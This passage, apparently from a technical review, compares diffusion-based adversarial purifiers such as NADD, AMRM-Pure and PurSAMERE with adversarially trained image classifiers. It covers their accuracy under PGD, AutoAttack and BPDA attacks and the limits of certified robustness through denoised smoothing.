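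| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% (PGD, 20 runs per gradient) | 75.83% | 512 |
| Adversarially trained | 92.16% | – | 67.73% | 10,000 |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against adversarially trained networks but weaker against these purifiers, so its figures are accurate for the networks and inflated for the purifiers. *NADD* lists three adversarially trained networks of this architecture, which score 61.04% to 63.38% under AutoAttack and 64.95% to 66.01% under PGD. NADD leads the best of them by 7.7 points under AutoAttack and trails it by 6.5 under PGD, as the paper acknowledges. By each system's lowest figure, NADD is 3.9 points behind.

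Dou and colleagues warn that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models and use PGD with exact gradients to compare purifiers. For the comparison with adversarial training they switch to AutoAttack, in the interest of fairness. The table sets both of their results beside the best baseline they list. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD |
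|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

AMRM-Pure leads on all three datasets under AutoAttack but trails on all three under the attack its developers consider more reliable. They also cite as an advantage that their purifier used no extra training images, while the baselines used a million. But adversarial training often gets its extra images from a diffusion model, and AMRM-Pure's best version is a diffusion model that runs at every prediction rather than during training.

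PurSAMERE's 67.9% looks like the best of the three results, but it is the least certain. The attack used to measure it replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity, an approximation that overstated DiffPure's robustness by almost 40 points. The purifier can also move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3, while an attack at 8/255 can move it by at most 1.74, so there is little reason to expect the purifier's output to follow the attacker's changes closely.

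Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE only with other purifiers, including DiffPure at 42.2% and ADBM at 47.7%, and label those results BPDA. Dou and colleagues list the same two numbers under PGD with exact gradients. The PGD label is almost certainly right, since several teams have measured DiffPure at about 80% under BPDA, so PurSAMERE was tested against a weaker attack than the other purifiers.

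PurSAMERE also trades clean accuracy for robustness. Widening its search radius from 2 to 3 raised accuracy under 20-step BPDA from 48.17% to 69.08% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%. Even if the 67.9% is accurate, it only matches the adversarially trained network in the table, which has 7.6 points more clean accuracy.

On ImageNet at 4/255, *NADD* claims the highest robust accuracy of any purification or adversarial training method, 44.23% under AutoAttack. Its adversarially trained baselines score between 28.04% and 39.11%, well below the 59.6% that Boytsov and colleagues had found on the leaderboard by 2024. The leaderboard network may well be larger than NADD's classifier, so comparing those two may also be unfair. *NADD* reports no PGD accuracy on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 its PGD accuracy was 11.6 points lower than its AutoAttack accuracy.

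The closest available test to a like-for-like comparison uses the same architecture and budget for every system and takes each one's lowest known accuracy. In that test, the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 leads AMRM-Pure by 5.6 points and NADD by 8.2. The standard error on 512 images is about 2.1 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

### The case for purification

Purification has advantages that a single robust accuracy figure doesn't show. One is that the classifier can stay unchanged. NADD works with an existing classifier, but this advantage is weaker for the other two purifiers. Hoang and colleagues retrained their classifier on purified images, and AMRM-Pure's accuracy under PGD was 50.57% without its fine-tuning, compared with 62.13% with it. Purification also moves the added computation to prediction time. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on a current graphics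 processor, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure.

Purifiers also do not depend on one type of attack, whereas adversarial training, as *NADD* points out, prepares a network for one norm. Hoang and colleagues list ADBM at 47.7% for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 53.5% for ℓ1 changes of 12 (summed over all pixel values) and 63.3% for ℓ2 changes of 1. That is respectable breadth for one purifier, but completing the argument would require testing a network trained only for ℓ∞ against the same three attacks. None of the three 2026 papers reports that test in its main comparisons.

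Purification's independence from the attack also has limits. With the same classifier and the same clean images, NADD's clean accuracy is 90.22% in the ℓ∞ table and 93.26% in the ℓ2 table, so the purifier must have had different settings. In the paper's own experiments, the best amount of added noise differed between the norms. An operator who does not know which attack is coming has to pick one setting for all of them. DiffPure's accuracy was only 3.13% against the smooth perturbations that Kassis and colleagues designed.

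In the ℓ2 test at ε = 0.5, NADD's lowest accuracy is 81.03%, compared with 78.80% for the best adversarially trained baseline of the same architecture. With a larger classifier, the two are nearly equal at 82.15% and 82.32%.

The strongest argument for purification is that some forms of it come with a proof. *NADD* traces the whole approach to denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, denoises and classifies them all, and returns the majority class. Suppose that class wins with probability p on each copy, and write p as Φ(z). A change of ℓ2 length r can lower this probability at most to Φ(z − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as:

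r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This argument does not rely on any attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. The result holds for any denoiser and any classifier, as long as they receive only the noisy copy.

A majority vote over many DiffPure runs meets that condition. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. If 99% of runs agree, no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.39 can alter the vote. A guarantee at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires about 99.85% agreement.

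The guarantees are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget. To rule out every change of 8/255 at this noise level, p would have to differ from 1 by less than one part in 10²⁴, which no practical number of runs can establish. Even if 100,000 runs all agree, the proven radius is only about 0.64 at 99.9% confidence. More noise would extend the radius but also hide the object. Provable variants of adversarial training also lose accuracy. One small network on RobustBench has 32.24% proven accuracy at 8/255 but only 44.73% clean accuracy.

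The proof does not automatically apply to newer purifiers. NADD pulls the image it is purifying back towards the input image, so the attacker's change also reaches the output through a path with almost no noise. PurSAMERE uses the same noise every time, so there is no probability p to measure.
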